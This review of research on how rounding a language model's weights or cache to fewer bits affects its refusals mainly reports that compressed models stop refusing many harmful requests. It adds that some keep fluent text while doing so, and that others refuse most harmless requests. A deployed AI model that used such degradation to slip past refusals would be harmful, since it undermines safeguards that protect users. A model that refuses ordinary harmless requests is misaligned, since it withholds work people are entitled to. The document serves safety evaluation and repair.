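Xu and colleagues report that Qwen-2.5-7B collapsed at 6 bits, Gemma at 2, and the other models at 2 or somewhere in between. On their own short list of direct harmful requests, Qwen lost 27.8% of its refusals at 6 bits and 83.3% at 5. This was part of a general breakdown that also showed up in perplexity, which reached 1,803 at 6 bits, 277 times the original. (The paper reports a 1,803-fold increase, but 1,803 is the perplexity itself.) The share of IFEval prompts on which Qwen followed every instruction also fell, from 69.5% to 16.8%.

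No number of bits below 8 is safe for every model. The paper extends this conclusion to every number of bits, but with a uniform 8-bit cache, no model's refusal rate on AdvBench moved by more than 0.6 points.

Gemma has the sharpest transition, losing 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. The mean squared error of its cache rises only 2.2-fold between the two settings, which lowers SQNR by 3.5 dB. The standard rule predicts a drop of 7.4 dB for this grid, but the noise model behind the rule no longer holds with so few levels. An engineer who saw only the 3.5 dB drop would have little reason to expect a model that refuses almost everything to nearly stop refusing, but would have had ample warning from perplexity.

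Xu and colleagues attribute such jumps to refusals with similar margins, which fail together. They use the same Gaussian margin model as the reward-model studies. Under it, random noise can flip at most half of a language model's refusals, but at 2 bits, ten of the eleven models lost more than half of theirs on AdvBench. Either the errors pushed the models towards compliance on most prompts, or the replies were so damaged that the labels no longer meant much.

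### Refusing the harmless and answering the harmful

The XSTest results suggest that damaged text partly explains the changes in refusal. At 2 bits, the models refused 48% to 99% of harmless requests and lost 31% to 83% of their refusals of harmful ones. Yi-1.5-9B's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%, while it lost 54.9% of its refusals of harmful ones. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a loss of the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than a general shift towards refusing or complying.

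A model that had only lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones would refuse both equally often. But at 2 bits, Yi refused 85% of harmless requests and, by the paper's figures, at most 58% of harmful ones. Qwen at 4 bits refused 97% of harmless requests and at most 45% of harmful ones. It is hard to see why rounding would make a model refuse harmless requests more often than harmful ones. A possible explanation is that WildGuard labels broken text differently depending on the request before it.

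The checks on the judge don't settle this. WildGuard agreed with human labels on 94% of 200 replies from four models, but the human annotators were told to count garbled replies as refusals. This level of agreement is enough to detect a loss of 40 points, but not to distinguish a loss of 0.8% from one of 1.7%. The choice of judge can affect the result even when the text is readable. *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026) shrank the cache by discarding most of its entries, and found that refusals fell when scored by a keyword judge but not when classifiers scored the same replies.

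The main results also come from greedy decoding, where the model always chooses its highest-scoring token. Xu and colleagues repeated four of the tests with random sampling, which most chat services use, and the average losses stayed within five points. Mistral's losses ranged from 14.0% to 18.6% over three runs. Sampling can also change the original model's answers between runs, so comparing Mistral's lost refusals with that variation would show how many of them a user would notice.

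### The signal-to-noise ratio in the refusal subspace

The proposed explanation starts from a short derivation. Let **h** be a vector of activations with d dimensions, and suppose that rounding adds noise with the same power σ² in every direction. The total noise power is dσ², so the signal-to-noise ratio of the whole space is

SNR(full) = |**h**|² / (dσ²)

Now take only the r dimensions that matter for refusal, and let **h**ₛ be the part of **h** that lies in them. The noise power there is rσ², so

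SNR(refusal) = |**h**ₛ|² / (rσ²)

Dividing the second by the first cancels σ² and leaves

SNR(refusal) = α × SNR(full), where α = (|**h**ₛ|² / r) / (|**h**|² / d)

α is the average signal power per refusal dimension, relative to the average over all dimensions. If refusal dimensions are typical, α is 1 and they are no more vulnerable than the rest. Their small number doesn't matter by itself, because fewer dimensions also collect less noise. They are vulnerable only if their signal is weaker than average.

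An α of 0.01 lowers refusal's signal-to-noise ratio by 20 dB. At 6.02 dB per bit, that is about 3.3 bits, so refusal in an 8-bit cache would have the signal-to-noise ratio that the whole space has at 4.7 bits. An α of 0.001 lowers the ratio by 30 dB, or about 5 bits. For example, if a cache has an average signal power of 1 per dimension and a noise power of 0.001, its signal-to-noise ratio is 30 dB. A refusal dimension with α = 0.01 then has 10 dB, and one with α = 0.001 has 0 dB, where noise and signal are equally strong.

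The paper's abstract presents as a finding that refusal features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to noise than the space as a whole, but Xu and colleagues never measured α. In their appendix, they state that if α is between 0.001 and 0.01, the formula gives a gap of the size they think they observed between refusals and perplexity. The experiments therefore aren't independent evidence for those values.

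The collapse points don't determine α either. If refusals and perplexity tolerated the same amount of noise, an α of 0.001 would make refusals fail about five bits before perplexity does. In most of these models the two fail within about a bit of each other, and in Gemma they fail together. A small α could still be correct if refusals tolerate far more noise than next-token prediction does, but then an engineer couldn't predict from α alone when refusals will fail.

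The assumption of equal noise in every direction is reasonable when all channels share one step and their values span many steps. It fails when a channel's values are all much smaller than the step, because they then round to the same level and the error depends on the values themselves. It also fails when each channel has its own step, as in the better cache quantizers. α counts all the signal power in a dimension, although a model can use only the part that differs between harmful and harmless requests. A dimension with a large constant value therefore has a high α but may carry only a faint refusal signal.

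In one experiment, Xu and colleagues measured noise along the refusal direction. They computed this direction at the most sensitive layer of Qwen and of Mistral and rounded that layer's cache to 3 bits. The error along the refusal direction was 8.2 times as large in Qwen as in Mistral, but the total error was also 4.5 times as large, so most of the difference came from Qwen having more noise overall. Xu and colleagues didn't report the strength of the signal along the refusal direction, which is needed to calculate α.

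An error along the refusal direction doesn't necessarily change behaviour. Kaya found that rounding weights to 4 bits moved the model's state along this direction even in builds and settings where refusals stayed the same. The direction itself can also change. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) reports that it turned by about 15 degrees after quantization to 4 bits, more than sampling error could explain, but did not turn detectably at 8 bits.

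### How outliers set the step

Outlier channels are the second part of the explanation. *OScaR* (2026) shows that a few channels in the keys have much larger magnitudes than the rest, while the values are more uniform. These outliers set the quantization step size for every channel that shares their scale.

For example, suppose one key channel covers a range of 30 and the refusal channels run from −3 to 3, a range of 6. A 4-bit grid divides the widest range into 15 steps of 2, so a refusal channel has only about four levels to use. With its own scale it would have steps of 0.4. The noise power would fall by a factor of (2/0.4)², or 25, which is 14 dB. In general, separate scales remove this share of the noise power in the refusal channels:

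1 − (average of the squared ranges of the refusal channels) / (widest range)²

Here that is 1 − 36/900, or 96%. If the refusal channels had a range of 27, it would be only 19%, because they would already use most of the grid.

Qwen lost 92.2% of its refusals when only its keys were rounded to 4 bits, and 0.6% when only its values were. Mistral lost 11.6% of its refusals when its keys were rounded and 8.8% when its values were, even though the keys had about 22 times the squared error of the values (a difference of 13 dB). Even a little noise flips some decisions when many of them are borderline.

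### A diagnostic for choosing the repair

Xu and colleagues turn this idea into a measure called *per-channel reduction* (PCR). They round the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits, with one scale for the whole layer, and find the layer where this loses the most refusals. They then repeat the test at that layer with a separate scale for each channel. PCR is the share of the losses that the separate scales prevent. At Qwen's first layer, rounding lost 68.8% of refusals with one scale and 31.2% with separate scales, so PCR is 1 − 31.2/68.8, or about 55%.

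They use the score, together with the number of sensitive layers, to define three types of failure:

- **Outliers crush the refusal channels.** PCR is high, and finer scales should repair the damage.
- **Refusal depends on the outlier channels.** PCR is low because those channels already use the whole grid. The repair is to keep the sensitive layers at 16 bits.
- **Damage builds up over many layers.** Repairing one layer isn't enough, whatever its PCR.

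The layer scan found differences between the models. Rounding the cache in Qwen's first layer alone removed 82.9% of its AdvBench refusals. The largest loss from rounding a single layer in Mistral was 22.3%, and 11 of its 32 layers each caused a loss of more than 10%. Under a fully 4-bit cache, all 465 of Qwen's lost refusals diverged from the original reply at the first token, while Mistral's typically diverged at about the sixth.

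The evidence for the failure types is weaker. None of the eleven models had a PCR below 50%, so none is a clear example of refusal depending on outlier channels. The paper assigns Qwen to this type when explaining some results, but Qwen's PCR on AdvBench was 74%, which is high by the paper's cut-off. Rounding only Qwen's outlier channels removed 16.1% of refusals, while rounding only the other channels removed 75.1%. The type also conflicts with the formula for α. Outlier channels have more signal power than average, so refusal dimensions there would have an α above 1 and be better protected from shared noise than the rest.

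Another result counts against the idea that Qwen's refusal signal is weak. Qwen kept all 515 of its refusals after the half of the channels with the smallest values were rounded. If refusal depended on low-power channels, this rounding should have removed many refusals, unless the test gave those channels their own, finer rounding step.

The score is also noisy. Gemma scored 100% because it lost three refusals with a shared scale and none with separate scales. When Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew random sets of 20 prompts, the number their procedure normally uses, Mistral's score ranged from 0% to 100%.

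They report that PCR predicted the right kind of repair for all nine main models and for OLMo-2, which they had held out of development. On 200 AdvBench prompts, the recommended repair cut OLMo-2's lost refusals from 58% to zero. But the recommended repair was finer scales for OLMo-2 and seven of the nine main models, and finer scales usually help. PCR was worse at predicting how much they help. At 2 bits, a quantizer with separate key scales prevented 22% of the losses in both DeepSeek-7B and Qwen, although their PCRs were 87.5% and 54.5%.

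### Equal average error, different refusals

That quantizer, KIVI, gives each key channel its own scale over a block of tokens and quantizes the values in groups of 32. *KVQuant* (2024) had already shown that giving each key channel its own scale improves perplexity at 3 bits. Xu and colleagues compared KIVI with their standard quantizer, which gives each token one scale, on eight models and recorded the mean squared error for each. This comes close to testing whether two caches of the same model behave alike when their SQNR is equal.

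| Model and bits | SQNR with KIVI, relative to one scale per token | Lost refusals, one scale per token | Lost refusals, KIVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 1.2 dB lower | 90.3% | 13.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 2 bits | 3.1 dB lower | 98.0% | 46.0% |
| Mistral-7B, 2 bits | equal | 80.2% | 46.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2 bits | equal | 58.1% | 17.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B, 2 bits | 0.5 dB higher | 41.6% | 1.2% |
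| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | 0.8 dB higher | 91.8% | 2.9% |

The quantization methods affect refusal differently, and for Qwen and Phi, ranking them by average error even gives the wrong order. The differences are far too large to come from judge errors. Qwen's net refusal rate, which is 10.0% with one scale per token and 85.8% with KIVI, confirms the result.

Average SQNR can miss so much because a low-power channel adds little error even when quantization rounds all its values to zero. The error power then equals the channel's own small power, so a few outlier channels can contribute more error than hundreds of ruined small ones. Where the error falls therefore matters more than its total, but this comparison can't show that KIVI preserved the refusal dimensions in particular. It might have preserved the model's abilities in general. *OScaR* describes KIVI as also keeping the newest tokens at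 full precision until a block fills up, which could have helped too if this version did the same.

Xu and colleagues also rotated the cache before rounding it, to spread the outliers over all the channels. At 2 bits, rotation cut the share of refusals lost from 91.7% to zero in Gemma and from 80.2% to 47.3% in Mistral, but raised it from 80.2% to 92.4% in Qwen.

### What the repairs achieve and cost

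The recommended repairs reduced lost refusals in all nine main models. *Group-64* gives each group of 64 channels its own scale.

| Model and bits | Repair | Lost refusals before | Lost refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | first 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | Group-64 | 91.8% | 2.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B, 2 bits | Group-64 | 46.2% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3 bits | Group-64 | 51.6% | 7.6% |
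| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 bits | first 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 bits | Group-64 | 19.9% | 5.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, 4 bits | Group-64 | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | Group-64 | 15.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4 bits | Group-64 | 0.8% | 0.2% |

These figures count only lost refusals, so a model with a repaired cache could still refuse too many harmless requests. The choice of repair mattered for Qwen, which still lost 88.2% of refusals with Group-64.

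Removing quantization noise from more layers did not always preserve more refusals. Qwen lost 3 of its 515 refusals when its first three layers were kept at 16 bits, but 30 when the fourth layer was also kept at 16 bits. Xu and colleagues suspect that a sudden boundary between precise and coarse caches disrupts layers adapted to a certain level of error, but they didn't test this.

The repairs use more memory than the paper states. It lists the overhead of Qwen's repair as 7%, which is the share of layers kept at 16 bits. But a 16-bit layer takes four times the space of a 4-bit one, so the whole cache grows by 21%. Phi's repair, listed at 47%, roughly triples the size of a 3-bit cache, to an average of 9.1 bits per number. A plain 8-bit cache would be smaller and, with 0.6% of refusals lost, safer. Group-64 adds half a bit per number if each scale and each offset takes 16 bits, which is an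 overhead of 12.5% at 4 bits, not the stated 3%.

For Mistral at 4 bits, a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests worked better than Group-64, reducing lost refusals from 15.2% to 0.6%. The reported figures imply that the prompt also raised Mistral's refusal rate before quantization from 63% to about 98%, which probably left far fewer borderline decisions. At 2 bits, the prompt increased lost refusals in four models, including Llama, where they rose from 58.1% to 74.4%.

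### FP8 caches in a real server

Simulated rounding might differ from the rounding on a real server. On an AMD chip that stored Qwen's cache as real 8-bit integers, one of 19 refusals flipped, the same one as in the simulation. Storing the cache as 4-bit integers lost all 19 refusals.

Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM on an NVIDIA graphics card, using 100 AdvBench prompts and two FP8 formats. E4M3 is the usual format, and E5M2 has one more exponent bit and one fewer mantissa bit.

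| Qwen-2.5-7B cache | Mantissa bits | Refusal rate | Lost refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform 8-bit (simulated, 520 prompts) | none (integer) | 99.0% | 0.2% |
| FP8 E4M3 | 3 | 93.0% | 7.1% (7 of 99) |
| FP8 E5M2 | 2 | 69.0% | 30.3% (30 of 99) |

All three caches use 8 bits, so the number of bits can't explain the differences. SQNR explains them better. E5M2 has one fewer mantissa bit than E4M3, which lowers SQNR by about 6 dB, and it lost four times as many refusals. The estimates are rough, but their 95% intervals (3.5% to 13.9% for E4M3 and 22.1% to 40.0% for E5M2) don't overlap.

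Comparing E4M3 with the uniform grid may help identify which channels matter for Qwen's refusals. Suppose keys range from −100 to 100. A uniform 8-bit grid has steps of 0.8 everywhere, while E4M3 has steps of 8 near 100 and about 0.1 near 1. E4M3 is therefore ten times coarser for outliers but several times finer for small channels. If refusals depended mainly on small channels, E4M3 should have preserved them better. It did worse, which suggests that errors in the large channels were responsible. However, the comparison isn't controlled, because the uniform cache had a scale for each token, whereas vLLM's *Quantized KV Cache* lists a single scale for each tensor among its FP8 options.

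According to vLLM's documentation for an earlier version, the FP8 format E4M3 usually reduces accuracy only minimally. Qwen-2.5-7B is unusually fragile, and the other ten models have no FP8 results. Even a uniform 8-bit cache raised Qwen's perplexity by 6% and cut its IFEval pass rate from 69.5% to 59.9%, while the other models' perplexity barely changed. These changes would have given some warning to an engineer who tested Qwen at 8 bits, but its refusals would not have.

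## Refusal in ready-made 8-bit, 4-bit and lower-bit models

People who run open models on their own machines usually download a build whose weights someone has already rounded. Audits of these builds report very different effects on refusals. In one, 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds refuse harmful requests up to 68 percentage points less often than the original models. In others, the same two methods change refusal rates by only a few points. Differences in how the researchers ran and scored the models probably explain much of this gap, and the number of bits explains little.

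### Fifty-one builds of six models

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) asked whether developers can skip safety tests on a quantized model that still writes good text. The study covers 51 builds of six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters. Forty are GGUF builds, at up to seven precision levels per model, from 16 bits down to Q2_K. The other 11 are 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds. Kadadekar gave each build 735 ordinary prompts, such as summaries and coding tasks, and 468 safety prompts.

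Kadadekar calls a build a *hidden danger* if its text quality is at most 2 points below the original's but its refusal rate is at least 10 points lower. The main quality measure is BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer. Nine builds meet this definition, and seven of them use AWQ or GPTQ. The bits per weight below come from Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), the report behind the study.

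| Format | Bits per weight | Builds | Largest change in judged refusal | Hidden dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8.0 | 4 | 2.6 points | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6.5 | 6 | 1.8 points | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.5 | 6 | 2.7 points | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.85 | 6 | 2.7 points | 0 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.5 | 6 | 8.2 points | 1 |
| Q2_K | 2.5 | 6 | 16.4 points | 1 |
| AWQ | about 4 | 5 | 56.8 points | 3 |
| GPTQ | about 4 | 6 | 51.4 points | 4 |

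The GGUF builds fit the mildest prediction of the SQNR rule, that behaviour changes more at fewer bits. Refusal rates hardly change between 8 bits and Q4_K_M, where the largest change is 2.73 percentage points, or six of 220 prompts. They change more at 3.5 bits and more again at 2.5, although Banterhearts puts the largest change at Q2_K at 9.1 points rather than 16.4. The rule doesn't predict whether refusals will rise or fall, and the largest changes at Q4_K_M and Q3_K_S were both increases, in Microsoft's phi-2.

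AWQ and GPTQ don't fit the prediction. They use about 1.5 bits more than Q2_K, which should give them roughly 9 dB more SQNR, yet they lost far more refusals. Kadadekar didn't measure SQNR, but average noise is unlikely to explain why the methods with more bits lost more refusals.

Refusal and social bias also changed by very different amounts within the same build. By Banterhearts' automatic scoring, the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-1B fell by 62 points in AWQ, but its share of unbiased answers on BBQ fell by only 6 points. In GPTQ, refusal fell by 68 points and unbiased answers by 21.

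### Phrase lists and judges

The 68-point drop comes from a detector that searches for about 15 refusal phrases. When a judge model is used instead, the drop is 44 points. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that four of the models refused, with the phrase detector's figure first and the judge's second.

| Model | Original | Q4_K_M | Q2_K | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 93.6 / 100.0 | 90.5 / 99.5 | 36.8 / 97.7 | 31.8 / 62.6 | 25.5 / 55.7 |
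| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.4 / 100.0 | 66.4 / 100.0 | 92.7 / 100.0 | 53.6 / 77.3 | 55.5 / 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.1 / 91.8 | 80.0 / 90.5 | 34.1 / 82.9 | 59.5 / 75.5 | 36.4 / 62.3 |
| phi-2 | 58.6 / 70.0 | 55.0 / 72.7 | 55.0 / 79.1 | no build | 3.2 / 41.9 |

At Q2_K, Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate falls 57 points when measured by the detector and 2 when measured by the judge. The model may have refused in words that weren't on the detector's list, or written broken text that the judge misclassified as refusals. Even at Q4_K_M, Llama-3.2-3B's rate falls 10 points by the detector and none by the judge, so the 2.73-point limit holds only for refusals measured by the judge.

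The hidden-danger label depends on this choice too. Kadadekar lists two GGUF builds as hidden dangers and a third as a near case, with losses of 11 to 14 points. By Banterhearts' judged rates, the three lost 3.6, 3.7 and 8.4 points, all below the 10-point threshold. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the main judge on 89.9%. Kadadekar reports that the relabelling moved none of the ten builds to another category. But the published losses match the phrase detector's figures, which a new judge can't change.

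AWQ and GPTQ builds lose refusals by both measures, so wording alone doesn't explain the losses. The size of the losses is less certain because the judge varied. Banterhearts' label counts imply that a Qwen model judged the originals and GGUF builds of the two Llama models, while Google's Gemma 3 judged their AWQ and GPTQ builds. If Gemma was stricter, refusals would appear to drop even if the replies were the same. Gemma judged all the builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B and phi-2, where the losses were 16 to 30 points.

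Phrase detection can also understate a loss. The study tested no 16-bit version of Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B, and used Q8_0 as the baseline for both. At Q8_0, Mistral-7B refused 23.6% of harmful prompts according to the phrase detector but 91.3% according to the judge, so there were few detected refusals to lose. Detected refusals fell by 16 percentage points in the AWQ build and 12 in the GPTQ build. The two largest drops the judge measured in the study, 56.8 and 51.4 points, are probably Mistral-7B's, because they exceed all those in the smaller models.

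### Better text and fewer refusals

Some of the builds that lost the most refusals scored higher on text quality than the original models. Llama-3.2-1B in GPTQ gained 8.5 points of BERTScore and 27.3 points of ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Banterhearts attributes this to models that stop refusing and so write longer, more fluent answers to harmful prompts. But Kadadekar measured quality on ordinary tasks, which a model has little reason to refuse. Rounding a small model to 4 bits rarely improves it this much, so something besides the weights may have changed.

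Kadadekar also tested whether quality and safety rise and fall together. The study computed correlations between quality and safety measures, 36 pairs in all, across the builds of each model. Every pair was positively correlated in some models and negatively correlated in others. For example, the correlation between BERTScore and refusal was positive in three models and negative in the other three.

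This is good evidence against using text quality to approve a build, but weaker evidence that the relationship reverses between models. If quality and safety were unrelated, the sign of each correlation would be random. All six models would then agree on the sign only once in 32 times, so about 35 of the 36 pairs would have mixed signs by chance. Most GGUF builds also hardly differ from their originals, which means many of these correlations reflect little but noise.

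### Rounding or the serving program

Banterhearts ran the GGUF builds and the originals in Ollama, a program based on llama.cpp, but ran the AWQ and GPTQ builds in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Any loss it measured for AWQ or GPTQ may therefore come from the change of program as well as the change of format.

The program that serves a model can greatly affect how often the model refuses. In *Technical Report 136*, from the same research programme, one model (apparently Llama-3.2-1B) refused 88% to 95% of AdvBench requests and 92.5% of jailbreaks in Ollama, but only 54% and 50% on other servers at 16 bits. The report attributes the gap to chat templates, the markers and fixed text that a program puts around a user's message. A GGUF file contains its own template, while the other servers take theirs from a separate configuration file.

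Refusal rates of 54% on 100 AdvBench prompts and 50% on 120 jailbreaks average 52%. If the original Llama-3.2-1B also refused 52% in Transformers, then AWQ lowered its refusal rate by 20 points rather than 62, and GPTQ by 26 rather than 68. This estimate is rough because the 52% comes from different servers, but it suggests that templates could account for most of the study's largest drop.

Templates probably don't explain all the losses. The gap between programs was 6 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 3 to 7 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, less than either model lost in AWQ or GPTQ. Poor builds are another possible cause. The researchers made the AWQ and GPTQ files themselves with default settings, and both Qwen2.5-1.5B builds also lost 13 to 14 points of BERTScore. Running the 16-bit originals in Transformers, with the same template as the quantized builds, would separate the effect of the program from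 the effect of rounding.

Rounding could also stop a model from responding properly to a correct chat template. Kaya cites *Quantization Breaks the Format* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2026), a paper on how weight compression undermines the safety that on-device models get from their chat format. A chat model learns to refuse in conversations where markers separate the user's turn from its own. If it stops responding to those markers, it may continue a request like an ordinary document, as a base model would. It might still refuse when it does respond to the markers.

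The GPTQ build of phi-2 may be an example. Its most common opening changed from an apology to a numbered answer beginning "research and identify", though a wrong template in Transformers could have the same effect. Either fault should also affect harmless prompts, for instance by making replies run on into an invented user turn. A model whose only change is fewer refusals should handle harmless prompts normally.

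### Internal probes and a screen based on wording

Kadadekar looked inside the AWQ and GPTQ builds for signs that would identify the hidden dangers. The refusal direction didn't identify them, because it barely changed in any build. Its cosine similarity to the original direction stayed above 0.97, so it turned by less than about 14 degrees. Certainty about the first token didn't identify them either. According to *Technical Report 146*, AWQ made the models less certain and GPTQ made them more certain, but both methods produced hidden dangers.

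Another test measured quantization error in the neurons most relevant to safety, defined as the 5% in each layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much error as the others, a difference of 1.4 dB if the ratio refers to power or 2.9 dB if it refers to amplitude. Both values are equivalent to less than half a bit. The ratio was about the same in the hidden-danger builds as in the other builds.

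These probes don't rule out a more targeted version of SQNR, one that measures noise only where safety behaviour depends on it, because the comparison used the wrong groups for that purpose. All 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds lost at least 12 points of refusal by the phrase detector. By Kadadekar's definition, four of them avoided the hidden-danger label only because their text also got worse. The comparison therefore tests whether the probes can distinguish builds that kept their text quality, and gives little evidence about why refusals fell. If a template caused part of the loss, no measure of error in the weights would have detected it.

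Changes in the wording of refusals were a better guide. Kadadekar's Refusal Template Stability Index combines four of them:

- the share of refusals that begin with the model's most common opening
- the share of refusals with an opening that no other refusal uses
- how evenly refusals are spread over the different openings
- the average length of a refusal

The index scales each change from 0 to 1 across the study and weights it by how strongly it correlates with lost refusals. Llama-3.2-1B in GPTQ scores 0.43. Use of its most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points, and its refusals became 68 tokens longer on average. With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flags all ten hidden or nearly hidden dangers and clears 23 of the 45 quantized builds.

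Kadadekar tested the index only on the 45 builds used to choose its features, weights and cutoff. Leaving out one build at a time and recalculating the weights gave the same result, but the features and cutoff stayed fixed. The index is also partly circular, because new wording both raises the score and makes the phrase detector miss refusals. It saves little work, since a developer has to collect replies to harmful prompts to calculate it, and a judge could score those replies directly.

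### The same methods in other audits

Other researchers have tested AWQ and GPTQ and found much smaller changes. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) compared nine chat models at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. A panel of six judge models scored about 322,000 replies. In seven of the nine models, attacks succeeded no more often against the 4-bit build than against the original. The clearest failure was SmolLM3-3B, where the attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. It had the weakest defences to begin with, so it probably had more refusals close to the boundary between refusing and complying.

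The study can't separate the effect of bit width from that of the quantization method, because all the 8-bit builds used GPTQ and all the 4-bit builds used AWQ. But it shows that AWQ at 4 bits doesn't generally destroy refusals.

Prasad and Pal found a larger risk in *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At a temperature of 1, their measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% in vulnerable models, even where the average success rate of attacks changed only modestly. Quantization and high temperature together mostly did less harm than the sum of their separate effects. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports similar instability without quantization. In Llama-3.1-8B, the flip rate across random seeds was 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. A quantized build that changes 5% of decisions may therefore differ from the original no more than runs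 of the original with different seeds differ from each other.

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tested five standard quantization methods on Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B before testing their own. On two sets of harmful English requests, FP8, AWQ and GPTQ changed the attack success rate by at most 2.9 points. A third test, MultiJail, uses harmful requests in several languages. The table averages the size of the change in safe replies across the models, regardless of direction.

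| Method | Bits for weights and activations | Average change, English | Average change, Korean and Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 8 and 8 | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |
| LLM.int8() | 8 and 8 | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| SmoothQuant (without Gemma) | 8 and 8 | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
| AWQ | 4 and 16 | 1.3 points | 4.1 points |
| GPTQ | 4 and 16 | 1.7 points | 8.2 points |

These results fit the prediction that fewer weight bits mean more change, though the changes grow much less than the rounding step does. The results also depend heavily on the prompts, since the same GPTQ builds look almost unchanged in English but clearly worse in Korean and Arabic.

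Thin margins alone don't explain the losses in Korean and Arabic, where all 12 of the 4-bit changes were for the worse. In Korean, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies to 15.2% of requests before quantization, 9.6% with AWQ and 6.9% with GPTQ. Noise with no preferred direction should usually raise a rate that low, since far more replies could become safe than could stop being safe. Either the rounding errors pushed the model towards compliance, or more of its Korean replies became nonsense, which the judge counted separately from safe replies.

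Two builds in the study look faulty. Llama-3.1-8B in GPTQ fell from 76.5% to 34.7% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, while attacks on it succeeded only about one percentage point more often. This is the reverse of Kadadekar's hidden dangers, where refusals fell and other abilities seemed intact. Gemma-7B in SmoothQuant, which rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits, produced almost entirely invalid text. Al Hakim and colleagues attribute this to sudden spikes in the activations. Spikes raise the crest factor and so lower SQNR, so SQNR might have predicted this failure even though the number of bits could not.

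Attacks on that Gemma build were scored as successful 100% of the time on both sets of English requests, but in the cache experiments WildGuard counted some garbled replies as refusals. A broken build can therefore look safe or unsafe, depending on the judge.

### Four methods at 4 and 2 bits

The quantization method that produces the most safe replies in one model can produce the fewest in another. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii et al., 2025) compared four methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. AWQ and QUIK round weights one at a time, and QUIK leaves some important weights unrounded. AQLM and QuIP# use vector quantization, which replaces a group of weights with an entry from a shared list. The table gives the percentage of safe replies to 1,067 difficult questions, scored by a judge model that agreed with human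 experts 92% of the time.

| Build | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. In both models, AQLM at 2 bits was safer than at least one 4-bit build, so the number of bits is a poor guide to safety when the methods differ. QuIP# is the only method in the table with both 4-bit and 2-bit builds. It was less safe at 2 bits in both models, though by only 0.2 points in Llama. On a second, easier set of questions, it lost a further 4 points in Llama and 7 in Mistral.

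Mistral-7B lost only 1.7 points when quantized with AWQ. Kadadekar's AWQ build of the same model had losses of at least 16 points, which are therefore unlikely to be typical of AWQ, although the prompts were different.

In Llama at 2 bits (QuIP#), nearly half of the drop in safe replies came from gibberish or repetition rather than unsafe replies. Five linguists rated 90.6% of the original model's replies as safe, against 78.8% of the 2-bit model's. Unsafe replies rose from 7.4% to 13.5%, and gibberish or repetition rose from 0.7% to 6.3%.

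The study also measured refusal separately from knowledge of what is safe. When the refusal direction was removed from a copy of Llama, only 63.3% of its replies were safe, but it scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, the same as the original. A developer who tested this copy only with multiple-choice questions, as SafetyBench does, would have missed the loss of refusal. By contrast, AQLM at 2 bits lowered Llama's share of safe replies by only 4 points but its SafetyBench score by 14.

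### Small models and a very large one

Small models seem more fragile, but the evidence is patchy. According to Al Hakim and colleagues, Kharinaev and colleagues found that larger models behave more consistently across quantization methods. The clearest failure in Prasad and Pal's study was in a 3-billion-parameter model. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026), which concerns small models for local devices, gives an example of a request that a model refused at 16 bits but answered in full in NF4. That is only one example, though, and some responses would change this way even if the overall refusal rate stayed the same. If the largest judge-scored drops in Kadadekar's study do belong to Mistral-7B, the damage in that study doesn't simply shrink as models get larger.

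Reflection's open-weight model Beam is at the other end of the scale, with 501.3 billion parameters, of which it uses 23.4 billion for each token. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the original 16-bit model with two builds that the company released for serving.

| Beam build | Size of weights | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
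| BF16 (16 bits) | 934 GiB | 88.9% | 81.5% |
| FP8 | 469 GiB | 89.7% | 81.6% |
| NVFP4 | 274 GiB | 88.5% | 82.1% |

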